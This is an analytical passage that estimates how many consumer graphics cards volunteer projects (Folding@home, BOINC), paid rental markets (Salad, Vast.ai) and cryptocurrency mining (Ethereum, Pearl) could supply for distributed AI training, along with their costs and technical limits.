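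The difference comes from complicated functions such as sines and exponentials. A GPU may have a circuit that calculates one in a single step, while an ordinary x86 processor needs many additions and multiplications. To compare different kinds of hardware, Folding@home counted the operations that an x86 processor would have needed. This is reasonable for comparing protein simulations, but it roughly doubles the total. The extra operations would not exist in training, which consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions.

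For their paper, Zimmerman and colleagues counted only machines that had taken part within three days. They calculated a peak of 1.01 exaFLOP/s, still in x86-equivalent operations, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. At the native speed they assumed for each GPU, 1.672 teraFLOP/s, the same hardware provides about 0.53 exaFLOP/s, less than a quarter of the headline figure.

That speed was deliberately low, however. Zimmerman and colleagues note that a GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, can reach 5 teraFLOP/s. The operations were also mostly in single precision, with 32 bits per number, and PC Gamer's *Folding@Home is now equivalent to an exascale supercomputer* compared them with consumer chips on that basis. Modern cards are much faster at the 16-bit arithmetic used in training. Epoch AI converts 2.43 exaFLOP/s directly into a training run, and Gensyn compares it with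 the 16-bit peak of GPT-4's data-centre chips, but neither corrects for these differences. It is safer to take the number of GPUs from Folding@home and the speed of each from the count of today's cards.

### From active machines to participation rates

Each share in the table is the number of active machines divided by the number in use at the time. The figure of 500 million computers for 2000 is rough, and the 2 billion home computers for the later years are Anderson's estimate. The last two rows use the central estimate of 150 million desktop graphics cards, which assumes the stock was about the same size a few years ago.

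| Project | Division | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SETI@home, first-year peak | 1 million participants ÷ 500 million computers | 0.2% |
| SETI@home, 2020 | 140,000 computers ÷ 2 billion computers | 0.007% |
| All BOINC projects, 2018 | 700,000 devices ÷ 2 billion computers | 0.035% |
| Folding@home, January 2020 | 30,000 devices ÷ 2 billion computers | 0.0015% |
| Folding@home, spring 2020 | 1 million devices ÷ 2 billion computers | 0.05% |
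| All BOINC projects, 2018 | 560,000 GPUs ÷ 150 million cards | 0.37% |
| Folding@home, spring 2020 | 280,000 GPUs ÷ 150 million cards | 0.19% |

The rates for graphics cards are several times higher than the rates for computers, because volunteers tend to own better machines than other people. The graphics card rates are also somewhat too high, because BOINC's GPUs include integrated graphics, and both projects had laptops and some institutional machines, which are not in the 150 million.

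The BOINC rate combines about 30 projects, but a training run would be one project competing with others for volunteers. If all 140,000 of SETI@home's computers in 2020 had contained a desktop card, its rate would have been 0.09%. On the same assumption, Folding@home's rate just before the pandemic would have been 0.02%. A fair range for one well-known project in ordinary times is therefore 0.02 to 0.1% of card owners, or 30,000 to 150,000 cards.

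A surge like the one in 2020 would bring in roughly 0.2%, or 300,000 cards. The 50-day method gives a higher rate of 0.45%, or about 680,000 cards, found by dividing 2.43 exaFLOP/s by the speed per GPU in the project's statistics. More than half of those cards had apparently not contacted the project in the last three days, and a training run can't use cards whose owners have left.

Anderson's estimate of the potential is far more optimistic. He multiplies 2 billion home computers by 3 teraFLOP/s each to get a peak of 6,000 exaFLOP/s. He cites studies suggesting that 5 to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, allows for availability, and concludes that volunteers could soon supply hundreds of exaFLOP/s. With 60% availability, that would be 180 to 360 exaFLOP/s, about 2,000 to 4,000 times what BOINC was delivering. A factor of 13 in that gap comes from using peak speeds,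 which were far higher than the speeds real machines delivered. The rest comes from the participation rate, which was 0.035% of computers instead of 5 to 10%.

Both participation figures could be correct only if fewer than 1% of computer owners had ever heard of volunteer computing, which is hard to believe after SETI@home's year of worldwide publicity. The 5 to 10% figure may describe people who try the program once, or people who were already interested when they heard of it. Either way, it is the wrong figure for estimating how many machines are active in a pool.

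The number of participating cards also has to be reduced for availability, because a card that returned a result in the last three days was not necessarily running the whole time. At 60% availability, 300,000 participating cards amount to about 180,000 running at any one time. With today's average speed of 40 TFLOP/s, those 180,000 cards would have the peak computing power of about 7,000 H100s. Closing the gap to the frontier with ten million cards would take a participation rate of almost 7%, more than thirty times the rate during the pandemic.

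### What moved people and what limited them

Voelz and his co-authors name scientific curiosity and a personal connection to a disease as common reasons for joining Folding@home. Other volunteers are gamers and computer enthusiasts who enjoy the technical challenge and earn points in proportion to the work their machines do. According to Zimmerman and colleagues, many people in spring 2020 also felt helpless and wanted to do something useful.

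Some volunteers care a lot about their points. SETI@home published rankings of individuals and of teams, which people formed by country, institution or type of computer. Some members recruited friends and family to improve their team's position, and a few bought powerful computers with several GPUs just for the project. But Anderson found that people with a high score in one project were reluctant to start from zero in another, so BOINC introduced a combined score for all its projects.

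Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted their own version of the BOINC program, but none of these campaigns brought a significant long-term increase in volunteers. Anderson puts the number of volunteers at about 200,000 in 2018, down from about a million around 2000. Surveys found that most were middle-aged men who worked in information technology.

Volunteers who already own the hardware and pay for an internet connection have only electricity as an extra cost. This cost is small for a processor running in the background but noticeable for a graphics card under full load. A gaming computer that draws 300 watts for 60% of the day uses about 130 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs $26 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Anderson points out that in a cold climate the computer's heat replaces some heating. In summer the heat is a nuisance, and fan noise is a nuisance all year.

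The move from desktops to laptops and phones also hurts volunteer projects. Portable machines spend much of the day on battery power, and BOINC runs on a phone only when it is plugged in and fully charged. Bowman told Inter Press Service that Folding@home lost users as people moved to laptops, although its total computing power grew because the remaining volunteers had better machines. This shift would affect a training pool less, because the count of 150 million cards already excludes laptops.

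### Would an AI project draw more people?

Gensyn argues that people have a strong reason to contribute to AI training, because a few companies control the most capable models and a pool could produce one that its contributors partly own. Gensyn has a commercial interest in this argument, but volunteers have already helped build AI systems without an emergency to prompt them. Between 2017 and 2021 they lent their computers to Leela Zero, a program that learned Go by playing more than ten million games against itself. Others have supported the chess program Stockfish since 2013. AI also attracts far more public attention than radio astronomy, and many of its enthusiasts own the graphics cards that a pool needs. The SETI@home team believes that future projects with the right promotion and incentives could attract many millions of computers.

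There are also good reasons to expect fewer volunteers. A sick relative or a pandemic can prompt people to donate computing power to medical research, but a language model offers no obvious equivalent motive, and some of the people who would donate to medicine are worried about AI or dislike it. Anyone can already download capable models for free, so volunteers would be paying months of electricity bills for a model that is probably weaker. They may also hesitate to donate to a start-up that hopes to profit from the result. Gensyn itself concludes that such projects can grow only so large when volunteers bear all the costs, which is why it wants to pay them.

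The second set of reasons seems stronger for a project that relies on donations alone. Leela Zero and Stockfish show that AI can attract loyal volunteers, but Gensyn gives no figures suggesting that either came near Folding@home's size. An AI project with a good cause and good publicity might match SETI@home's 0.1% of card owners. To match the 0.2% reached in spring 2020, it would probably need something as urgent as the pandemic, and it would have to keep those volunteers for the whole run.

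### Why training would get less from the same volunteers

Even with the same number of volunteers, a training project could make less use of their machines. Pande's group designed Folding@home around calculations that needed no contact between machines. The project ran thousands of short simulations of a protein from the same starting point, rather than one very long simulation, and counted how many of the proteins folded. If a volunteer switched off a computer, the project lost or delayed only that simulation. In training, no machine can continue for long without the combined results of all the others, so a slow or missing machine can hold up the rest or have its work left out of the model.

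Training would also require home connections to carry much more data than these projects did. SETI@home processed about 25 kilobytes of data per hour of processor time, according to *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*. Folding@home's 6 terabytes an hour came from around a million devices, or about 6 megabytes each. In the INTELLECT-1 training run, each node had to exchange a 10-gigabyte update (10 billion parameters at 8 bits each) about every 45 minutes. Training needs a great deal of both memory and communication, and Anderson warns that volunteer computing is a poor fit for work that needs a lot of either.

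The science projects could also accept almost any machine. SETI@home's programmers and volunteers wrote dozens of versions of its software for different processors and graphics chips, and even an old computer could eventually finish a small task. Some low-communication training methods require each node to hold the whole model, so a run that needed 12 GB of graphics memory would exclude more than half of today's cards.

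Checking the work was also easier than it is in AI training. BOINC sent each task to two computers and accepted the answer if the results matched, which at first halved the useful computing power. Later it checked only a sample of the tasks from machines with a good record, which cut the loss at SETI@home to a few percent. A wrong answer about one piece of radio data did not affect the other pieces, whereas a bad update in training can damage the shared model.

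## How much idle hardware payment brings in: Vast.ai, Salad and similar markets

Volunteers pay for their own electricity, while companies such as Vast.ai and Salad pay owners by renting out their cards for an hourly fee. Yet the two markets have only around 26,000 cards between them, compared with the 560,000 GPUs that volunteers had connected to BOINC in 2018. This suggests that cost isn't what keeps most owners away, although the paid fleets are smaller partly because the companies can pay only for work that customers want done.

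### How the two markets work

Salad rents out gamers' computers. Owners install a Windows app that can start automatically when the computer is idle. According to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, the computer needs at least 16 GB of RAM and 70 GB of free disk space, and owners must keep games closed while a job runs. They can take their earnings through PayPal or as gift cards and games.

A stranger's program running on a home computer might read the owner's files, and the owner might copy the customer's model. According to Salad's *The orchestration cloud*, each job runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the owner's system keeps separate from everything else. If anything on the owner's side tries to get into the virtual machine, Salad's software destroys it and bans the owner's computer. Customers choose one of four priority levels and pay by the second, at rates starting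 at 1.5 cents an hour. When an owner's machine goes offline, the software restarts the job on another machine with the same type of card.

Owners who rent out their machines on Vast.ai, called hosts, set their own prices. They can offer a machine at a fixed price until an agreed date, with a discount for long bookings, or let customers bid for it. The highest bidder's job runs and the others pause. These interruptible rentals cost customers 50 to 80% less than fixed-price ones, according to Vast.ai's *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?* (2026). Customers typically pay about 25% more than the host earns, so Vast.ai keeps about a fifth of the payment.

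The share of revenue that Salad pays to computer owners is harder to establish. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* cites a 2021 estimate that users' computers had generated $3.6 million and their owners had received $500,000, or about 14%. Salad was mining cryptocurrency at the time, so the share may be quite different now.

Hosting on Vast.ai is more like running a small server business than lending out a gaming computer. Hosts have to install Linux, configure their network and keep the machine available until the rental contract ends. Vast.ai speaks of "hundreds of providers" and has advertised more than 10,000 GPUs, which implies between 10 and 100 cards per provider. TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU* describes a gaming card offered in a machine with an AMD server processor and 451 GB of memory. Many of these cards are therefore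 not idle hardware, because their owners bought them to rent out.

### How many cards they have

Published figures for Salad's fleet range from 11,000 to over a million, but the large ones are cumulative. In June 2026, Salad's home page mentioned "over 1 million individual nodes", which resembles the one million downloads Salad claimed in 2022. The page also listed "450k+" earning nodes, but according to Salad's newer home page, this is the number of GPUs that have contributed at any time since 2018.

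The daily figures conflict too. Tom's Hardware credited Salad with more than 60,000 daily active GPUs in 2026, but Salad's own home page listed 11,000 in June and 16,000 in November. The 60,000 is probably an old number. Salad's fleet has certainly been larger, since efactory's *Salad Raises $17 Million Series A Funding Round* (2022) reports 30,000 daily active machines. The best figure for a pool in late 2026 is 16,000.

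Even that overstates how many cards work at the same time. Salad explains in its help page *Network Monitor* that a 24-hour job may need several machines in turn, because owners connect for only part of the day. Payouts give a rough upper limit on the number of cards. Salad has paid owners a little over $7 million since 2018. If it had paid all of that in one year, at the 6 cents an hour that a mid-range card now earns, the money would have covered about 13,000 cards running around the clock. Since the payments cover more than eight years, the real number is probably a few thousand.

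Vast.ai shows its counts for each type of card only to registered hosts (*GPU Market Metrics*), so outsiders have to estimate them. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) puts the number of machines with cheaper cards at about 2,000. On 31 May 2026, Basu found 64 offers each for the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090, 20 for Nvidia's older A100 data-centre chip and 10 for the H100. The three identical counts suggest that the search stopped at 64 results, so the true numbers for the gaming cards are probably higher.

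Thunder Compute, a competitor of Vast.ai, checked verified hosts in the United States and Canada daily (Peterson 2026, *Vast.ai Alternatives (November 2026)*). On an average day, 26 hosts offered an RTX 5090, 21 offered an RTX 4090 and one offered an H100. Some hosts have several cards, and the counts exclude other countries, but these are small numbers for anyone who wants to assemble thousands of identical cards.

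Salad's 16,000 daily cards are about 0.01% of the world's 150 million desktop cards, below the 0.02 to 0.1% estimated for a single well-known volunteer project. More cards would probably join if there were more work, so the low share doesn't prove that owners dislike being paid. Salad labels demand for some cards as low, which means that more owners are waiting than there are jobs, and its app can mine cryptocurrency while they wait. On Vast.ai, customers were using only about 57% of the cheaper machines before a new coin called Pearl drew miners to them in May 2026.

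### What a card costs to rent

The table gives prices per card-hour. The two Vast.ai columns can't be read as a trend, because Basu recorded offers during the Pearl rush and Peterson's figures cover only verified North American hosts. Salad's prices are the lowest it has advertised, and those for the RTX 3090 and 4090 come from an undated Salad press release.

| Card | Vast.ai, 31 May 2026: lowest and median | Vast.ai, 3 November 2026: median | Salad: lowest advertised |
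|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $0.16 and $0.34 | – | $0.10 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.40 and $0.94 | $0.52 | $0.18 |
| RTX 5090 | $0.30 and $1.20 | $0.77 | $0.25 |
| H100 | $1.47 and $4.18 | $2.40 | – |

Prices change quickly. In the month to 3 November, the daily median price for an RTX 4090 ranged from $0.48 to $1.03. Customers on Vast.ai also pay separately for bandwidth, which adds to the cost of a training run in which computers constantly exchange updates.

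### What the owner of an RTX 4090 earns

Tom's Hardware puts the power draw of a busy RTX 4090 at 350 to 450 watts. Running the card around the clock at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour costs $40 to $50 a month in electricity. SMARTmania assumes 550 watts for the whole computer, which raises the bill to $60.

According to SMARTmania, Salad's average payout for this card in November 2026 was about 6.20 Czech koruna an hour, or 30 cents at 21 koruna to the dollar. At that rate, a machine running all month would bring in about $215, or $155 after electricity. At the Czech household price of 7 koruna (33 cents) per kilowatt-hour, the owner would keep about $80.

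When customers pay the November median of $0.52 an hour, a Vast.ai host receives about $0.42. If customers rent the machine 57% of the time, the host earns about $173 a month and pays roughly $38 for electricity, including power used while idle, which leaves a profit of about $135. Hosts can't count on full occupancy, which would raise the profit to about $240.

Few owners will earn as much as the Salad calculation suggests, because most people use their computers for part of the day and there are gaps between jobs. Salad's total payout of $7 million across 450,000 cards is about $16 per card. Many of those cards were slower models, and many owners presumably left quickly, but $16 in total is still far less than $155 a month.

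These returns also exclude the price of the card, which is reasonable only for someone who already owns it. Vast.ai puts typical earnings for an RTX 5090 at $0.30 to $0.60 an hour, so at 80% occupancy a $3,000 card would take 9 to 17 months to pay for itself, not counting the cost of electricity or the rest of the machine. A business might accept that, but a gamer has to weigh the money against fan noise and a hot room.

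### At what price lending pays

An owner who already has the card profits from lending it when the hourly payout exceeds the hourly electricity cost, which is the computer's power draw in kilowatts times the price per kilowatt-hour. The table applies this to three computers, using electricity prices from Tom's Hardware and SMARTmania, plus 8 cents per kilowatt-hour as an example of the price in a country with cheap power. The 250-watt power draw for the RTX 3060 computer is an assumption.

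| Computer | Break-even at $0.08 per kWh | At $0.15 | At $0.33 | Most an owner could get at H100 rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, 250 W | 2 cents an hour | 4 cents | 8 cents | 5 cents |
| RTX 4070, 300 W | 2 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents | 11 cents |
| RTX 4090, 550 W | 4 cents | 8 cents | 18 cents | 32 cents |

The last column reflects competition from data centres. An H100's peak 16-bit speed equals that of about 40 RTX 3060s, 17 RTX 4070s or 6 RTX 4090s. If an H100 rents for $2.40 an hour, a buyer who cares only about cost would pay at most 6 cents an hour for an RTX 3060. If the platform keeps a fifth, the owner gets about 5 cents.

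Salad's average payout for an RTX 4070 is about 6 cents an hour, so the owner breaks even when electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and loses money in Czechia, where it costs more. The payout for an RTX 4090 covers electricity at up to about 54 cents per kilowatt-hour, so lending one is profitable in almost any country. Vast.ai's guide *Optimize Your Earnings* advises hosts to set their minimum bid close to the cost of power, and some seem to do so. In March 2026 the price-comparison site GPU Hunt listed interruptible RTX 4090s in the Netherlands for 11 cents an hour. After Vast.ai's share, that would just cover a power draw of 550 watts at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour.

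Nobody has published a measurement of how many owners would lend at each price, but the break-even figures indicate which owners have a reason to. At 5 cents an hour, the owner of an RTX 3060 who pays 15 cents per kWh for electricity would make about $8 a month by running the computer day and night, which few people would bother to do. At 11 cents an hour, the owner of an RTX 4070 would make nearly $50 a month at the same electricity price, but only about $8 in Czechia, where power costs more. A paid pool would therefore consist mostly of expensive cards, plus mid-range ones in places with cheap power. The roughly four million home cards with 24 GB or more are a better starting point for estimating paid supply than all 150 million.

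### What a rented pool would cost

If a buyer kept 10,000 RTX 4090s running for 100 days, replacing every machine that dropped out, the cards would perform 4.3e24 FLOP at 165 TFLOP/s each and 30% utilisation. That is slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's training compute. A hundred thousand cards would perform 4.3e25 FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3.1-405B's training compute. In a data centre, where 40% utilisation is realistic, about 1,240 H100s could match the smaller pool and 12,400 could match the larger one.

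| Hardware and hourly price | Work of 10,000 RTX 4090s | Work of 100,000 RTX 4090s | Cost per 1e24 useful FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, Salad's lowest price, $0.18 | $4.3 million | $43 million | $1.0 million |
| RTX 4090, Vast.ai median, $0.52 | $12.5 million | $125 million | $2.9 million |
| RTX 4090, Vast.ai's October peak, $1.03 | $25 million | $247 million | $5.8 million |
| H100, Vast.ai, $2.40 | $7.1 million | $71 million | $1.7 million |
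| H100, Thunder Compute, $3.20 | $9.5 million | $95 million | $2.2 million |
| H100, CoreWeave, $6.16 | $18 million | $183 million | $4.3 million |

The H100 prices come from Peterson. Vast.ai's is the least relevant, since so few hosts there offer the chip that anyone who needs 1,240 of them would have to go to a larger cloud company. Before the distribution penalty, the gaming cards are cheap compared with CoreWeave, which specialises in large linked clusters. With Epoch AI's penalty factor of 6 for 10,000 nodes, even Salad's lowest price comes to about $6 million for the equivalent of 1e24 FLOP on a single site, which is more than any of the H100 prices in the table.

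The markets also couldn't supply these pools at the listed prices. Ten thousand RTX 4090s would equal more than half of Salad's daily fleet of all models. Basu estimates that Pearl miners took over only about 740 machines on Vast.ai, and prices for the cheaper cards still rose 38%, partly because of general demand for AI. If a third of the four million large-memory home cards are RTX 4090s, a pool of 100,000 would require about 7.5% of all RTX 4090s in existence. Even a much higher price might not attract that many within a few months.

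### Why customers mostly rent cards for other work

Most jobs on these markets fit on one machine and finish quickly. Civitai, an AI image website, generates 10 million images a day on about 600 Salad cards, or one image every five seconds per card. If a machine goes offline, another can generate the missing image without delaying the others. Other customers convert speech to text or simulate molecules, work that also splits into independent pieces.

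Customers also use these markets for some small-scale training. Civitai trains over 15,000 LoRAs a month on Salad. A LoRA is a small add-on that teaches an existing image model a new style or character, and a single graphics card can train one. Vast.ai's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026) recommends gaming cards for adapting smaller models and data-centre chips such as the H100 for training large language models. Salad tells customers that its shared network is unsuitable for training that needs NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

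Contract lengths are another obstacle. According to Vast.ai, customers want machines for weeks or months for training runs, but only hours or days for automated inference (running finished models). A host with a rack of servers can promise a month, but a gamer can't give up their computer for that long. Vast.ai's customers also search for eight-GPU machines about twice as often as for single cards. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of cloud providers by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reports that Vast.ai arranges whole clusters on request, and criticizes the fact that customers can't find out which company operates the machines.

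### New entrants

Two start-ups are also building markets for inference on idle gaming computers. FAR Labs, based in Abu Dhabi, plans to split a model into pieces that run on different machines. Evolving Edge, in Austin, Texas, distributes jobs with software that data centres already use and lets owners inspect the program on their computers. Tom's Hardware found no payout rates for either and treats their claims about cost and speed as unproven until the networks operate at scale.

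On 10 November 2026, the US patent office granted Microsoft a patent, "Opportunistic Micro-training on Edge Devices Using Spare GPU Utilization", for a system that would train AI models on devices' spare GPU capacity. According to SMARTmania, the software would look for parts of the training calculation that don't depend on each other and divide the work so that devices exchange as little data as possible. It would give each consenting owner's PC, laptop or phone a task that matches its spare capacity, and pause the task if the device became too hot or its owner needed the power.

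To catch faulty or faked results, the system would compare several devices' answers to the same task, much as BOINC did, and would duplicate a similar amount of work. It would give more weight in the model to results from devices with a good record and less weight to late results.

The patent mentions credits that owners might exchange for software, access to the trained model or money, but gives no amounts. Microsoft has announced neither a product nor a launch date, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train*, so the patent has not yet added any cards to the supply.

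## What happened to mining fleets, and what new coins can assemble

A cryptocurrency pays in newly created coins, so unlike Salad and Vast.ai, it doesn't depend on customers. It can reward anyone who does the arithmetic its rules require, even if nobody needs the results. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, worked this way until September 2022. By then it was paying for the work of perhaps 15 million graphics cards, nearly a thousand times Salad's daily fleet.

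### Why Ethereum attracted graphics cards

A cryptocurrency needs a way to decide who may add the next block of transactions to its shared record. Under proof of work, computers compete to guess a number that passes a test, and the winner adds the block and receives new coins. Each guess is called a hash, and the number of guesses per second is the hash rate. *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability* (De Vries, 2022) puts Ethereum's hash rate at 871 terahashes per second (TH/s), or 871 trillion guesses per second, on the day before it stopped using proof of work.

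Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that can do nothing else. Neumueller explains in *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin* that Ethereum's designers chose a puzzle on which specialised chips would have little advantage, so that people with ordinary equipment could compete. Gaming cards suited the puzzle well. An owner only had to install a program and join a mining pool, whose members share their winnings to get a small, steady income instead of a rare prize.

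Ethereum mining paid well. Shortly before the Merge ended it, an RTX 3090 still brought in about $2.80 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022). De Vries calculates that miners together earned about 13,000 ether a day, worth $22.1 million.

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, a change known as the Merge, and stopped paying miners for guessing. The software now picks at random who adds the next block, with odds that depend on how many coins each participant has deposited. The minimum deposit is 32 coins, worth about $50,000 at the time. A faster computer no longer improves the odds, and De Vries cites a suggestion that a hobbyist's Raspberry Pi drawing 8 watts could do the job.

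### How many cards there were

Nobody registered the cards, but dividing the network's hash rate by that of a typical card gives an estimate of how many there were. The typical card is hard to choose, and the table shows how much the estimate depends on that choice.

| Assumption about the cards | Rate per card (million hashes per second, MH/s) | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| All RTX 3090 Ti, the fastest card De Vries considers | 132 | 6.6 million |
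| All RTX 3080, from Tom's Hardware | 95 | 9.5 million |
| Median card in McDonald's data, at the efficiency of 2022 benchmarks | 52 | 17 million |
| A mix with many older cards, from Tom's Hardware | 45 | 20 million |
| Median card in McDonald's data, at the efficiency of one pool's members in 2021 | 41 | 21 million |

The middle and bottom rows use *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021), which estimated electricity use and did not count cards. McDonald collected thousands of user benchmarks, in which the median card drew 109 watts while mining. Multiplying that figure by the hash rate per watt gives the card's hash rate. The median gives a slow card the same weight as a fast one, so the figures in these rows are probably somewhat high.

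McDonald's running estimate of the network's power was 2.44 gigawatts just before the Merge, down from a peak of 3.3 gigawatts (range 2.3 to 4.6) in May 2022. De Vries gives a much wider range, from 0.42 gigawatts if every miner had used the most efficient specialised machine to about 9 gigawatts, the most miners could have afforded at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The upper limit is of little use for counting cards, because it implies about 600 watts for each of 15 million cards, far more than they drew.

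The number of cards can also be checked against sales figures. The consulting firm Bitpro estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards in about 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* (2022) divided this by an average price of $1,056 to get 14.2 million cards. Miners probably bought fewer, because they wanted better cards than the average buyer, but they also owned cards from earlier years.

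Peddie's firm gave a much lower estimate. Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021) reports the firm's figure: miners and speculators bought 25% of that quarter's cards, or about 700,000. Manufacturers were shipping about 12 million desktop cards a quarter at the time, so the 25% can only refer to the faster models. At that rate miners would have bought about 4 million cards in 18 months, which seems too few to account for the hash rate unless most of the fleet was older.

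An estimate of 10 to 20 million GPUs mining Ethereum in September 2022 seems fair, with a middle figure of 15 million. An unknown number of specialised machines also contributed to the hash rate, which lowers the estimate a little. Even 10 million would be about 35 times the number of GPUs Folding@home had at its pandemic peak. It would also match the number of cards needed to close the gap between the small example pool and the frontier, although many of Ethereum's cards were much slower than that calculation requires.

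Miners bought most of these cards for mining, so they were not idle gaming cards. McDonald examined about 70,000 active machines in one large pool in late 2021. Machines below 100 MH/s, which probably had a single card, made up 31% of the total but only 3% of the hash rate. Those above 350 MH/s, typically rigs with about six cards, supplied 74% of the hash rate. Fifteen million cards would be a tenth of today's desktop stock, but that does not mean 10% of gamers took part.

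### Where the cards went

Miners could switch their graphics cards to another coin, but each coin's network pays out a roughly fixed number of coins a day, so twice as many miners earn half as much each. A week before the Merge, Harper and Vera (2022) calculated in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* that the alternatives could take 139 TH/s, about 16% of Ethereum's hash rate. Beyond that, an average miner paying 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would no longer cover the electricity bill.

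Far more miners than that tried to move to other networks. Neumueller added up four alternative networks and found that their combined hash rate rose from 77 TH/s a week before the Merge to 464 TH/s on the day, then fell to 197 TH/s by March 2023. These totals overstate the number of cards, because one of the four, Ergo, uses a different puzzle on which a card makes about twice as many guesses. Even without correcting for that, the lasting gain was 120 TH/s, or 13% of what Ethereum had lost, so Harper and Vera's forecast was close.

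Mining income collapsed within days of the Merge. Tom's Hardware tested an RTX 3090 that day and found that mining Ethereum Classic, the closest substitute, would earn 33 cents a day. The computer used 96 cents of electricity a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Mining Ergo directly might have left a daily profit of 70 cents. Ethan Vera, whose company Luxor ran an Ethereum mining pool, told followers that even new hardware with power below 3 cents per kilowatt-hour lost money on Ethereum Classic. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* reports his estimate that 20 to 30% of miners had already shut down.

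A month later, 23% of the former Ethereum fleet was mining other coins, according to figures quoted in *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022). The equivalent of 232,000 RTX 3070s, or 1.6% of the old fleet, had stopped in the previous week. The whole fleet was therefore equivalent to about 14.6 million RTX 3070s, which fits the estimate above. The equivalent of about 3.4 million was still running, mostly at a loss for anyone who paid normal electricity prices.

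Many of the rest went to gamers. Neumueller notes that enough used cards went on sale to affect chip designers and manufacturers, but nobody could track individual cards, so there is no reliable count. Prices had been falling since well before the Merge. Hashrate Index (2022) found that the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 each lost about 60% of their price between August 2021 and August 2022. Harper and Vera expected some owners to keep their rigs in case another coin became profitable. The number of cards that were stored or scrapped is unknown.

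The buildings and power connections were often reused for Bitcoin mining. Graphics cards earn almost nothing mining Bitcoin (Neumueller calculates that an RTX 3090 would need two weeks to earn one cent), but Bitcoin companies were short of space. De Vries cites a report that 250,000 to 500,000 new Bitcoin machines sat unused for lack of rack space. An owner with cheap power could make more money by clearing out the graphics cards to make room for Bitcoin machines than by finding new work for the cards.

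Some mining companies moved into AI instead. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner but grew into a cloud company by buying data-centre chips. Hive, a Canadian miner, rented out part of its old fleet for AI and other computing, and Hut 8 turned to building data centres. These companies are well known because they succeeded, and their old fleets were a small part of the total. McDonald reports that Hut 8 spent $30 million on GPUs in 2021, probably 20,000 to 60,000 of them, for a hash rate of 1.6 TH/s, which is about 0.2% of the network.

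### Why mining rigs are bad at training

A mining card receives a short description of the next block, makes billions of guesses and occasionally sends back an answer. It hardly needs the rest of the computer, so miners spent as little as possible on everything except the cards. McDonald found that the other parts of a dedicated rig might draw only 20 watts, compared with over 700 for six cards.

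The connection between the cards is the biggest problem. A gaming computer usually links its card to the processor through 16 data lanes, which carried about 16 gigabytes a second in the generation common at the time. Miners typically attached each card with a cheap adapter that used a single lane, at 1 gigabyte a second or less. The 16-bit gradient of a model with 1 billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes. Moving it off the card takes an eighth of a second over 16 lanes, two seconds over one, and less than a hundredth of a second over the H100's dedicated links. In ordinary training, this delay recurs after every batch.

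A miner's cheap processor and few gigabytes of main memory are also a problem, because training software has to prepare text, load programs and move data for six cards at once. Many rigs would fail Salad's minimum requirements.

Mining cards often had 8 GB of memory or less, because Ethereum's puzzle fit in that. In November 2021, the 8 GB version of AMD's RX 580 made up a third of the AMD cards tracked by the mining program HiveOS, and about 15% of all the cards it tracked. The RX 580 dates from 2017 and has no tensor cores, so it performs around 6 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, less than a tenth of an RTX 3090's rate.

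Miners also chose their sites for cheap electricity and needed very little bandwidth. A farm with 1,000 cards in 167 rigs and a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take 37 hours to send a 10-gigabyte update, the size used for INTELLECT-1, from every rig. If the rigs first combined their updates over the farm's own network, the farm could upload a single 10-gigabyte update in 13 minutes. A farm can therefore work as one node in a low-communication run if somebody solves the memory problem.

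Most of these defects are in the rig, so they no longer affect the cards once its owner sells them. An RTX 3080 that spent two years in a mining rig works normally in a gaming computer with 16 PCIe lanes and an adequate processor.

### What is left of the fleet in 2026

If Ethereum's 15 million cards averaged 25 TFLOP/s, a guess that allows for the many older models, they had the peak computing power of about 375,000 H100s. By this estimate, the largest mining fleet ever had only slightly more computing power than Colossus 1, a single data centre that xAI rents to Anthropic.

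The cards that miners bought in the boom are now between four and a half and six years old. If half of the old fleet still works, that half amounts to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the central estimate for all desktop cards. Most of these working cards are probably in gamers' computers, and are no easier to recruit than any other card. Only the cards still in mining rigs form a separate reserve. The 120 TH/s still mining other coins in March 2023 would equal at most about 2 million RTX 3070s, and many of those have surely stopped since.

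The old fleet is therefore not an untapped supply of cards for a training pool, but it does show what payment can do. Ethereum paid miners $22.1 million a day, or about $1.50 per card before electricity, which was enough to keep 15 million cards running. A training project that paid 10 million cards the same rate for 100 days would spend $1.5 billion. Ethereum never had to raise that much from customers, because speculators bought the coins.

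### Pearl, a coin that pays for matrix multiplication

Computers compete to mine Pearl, the coin that drew miners to Vast.ai in May 2026, by multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), which is most of the computation in AI training. Pearl's developers call this "proof of useful work" and promote it as a way to secure a currency and run AI with the same electricity. Pearl's main network started in late April, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026), or around March, according to Basu. On 15 May the cloud company Together AI announced a partnership with Pearl, and a popular mining program, alpha-miner, became publicly available the same day.

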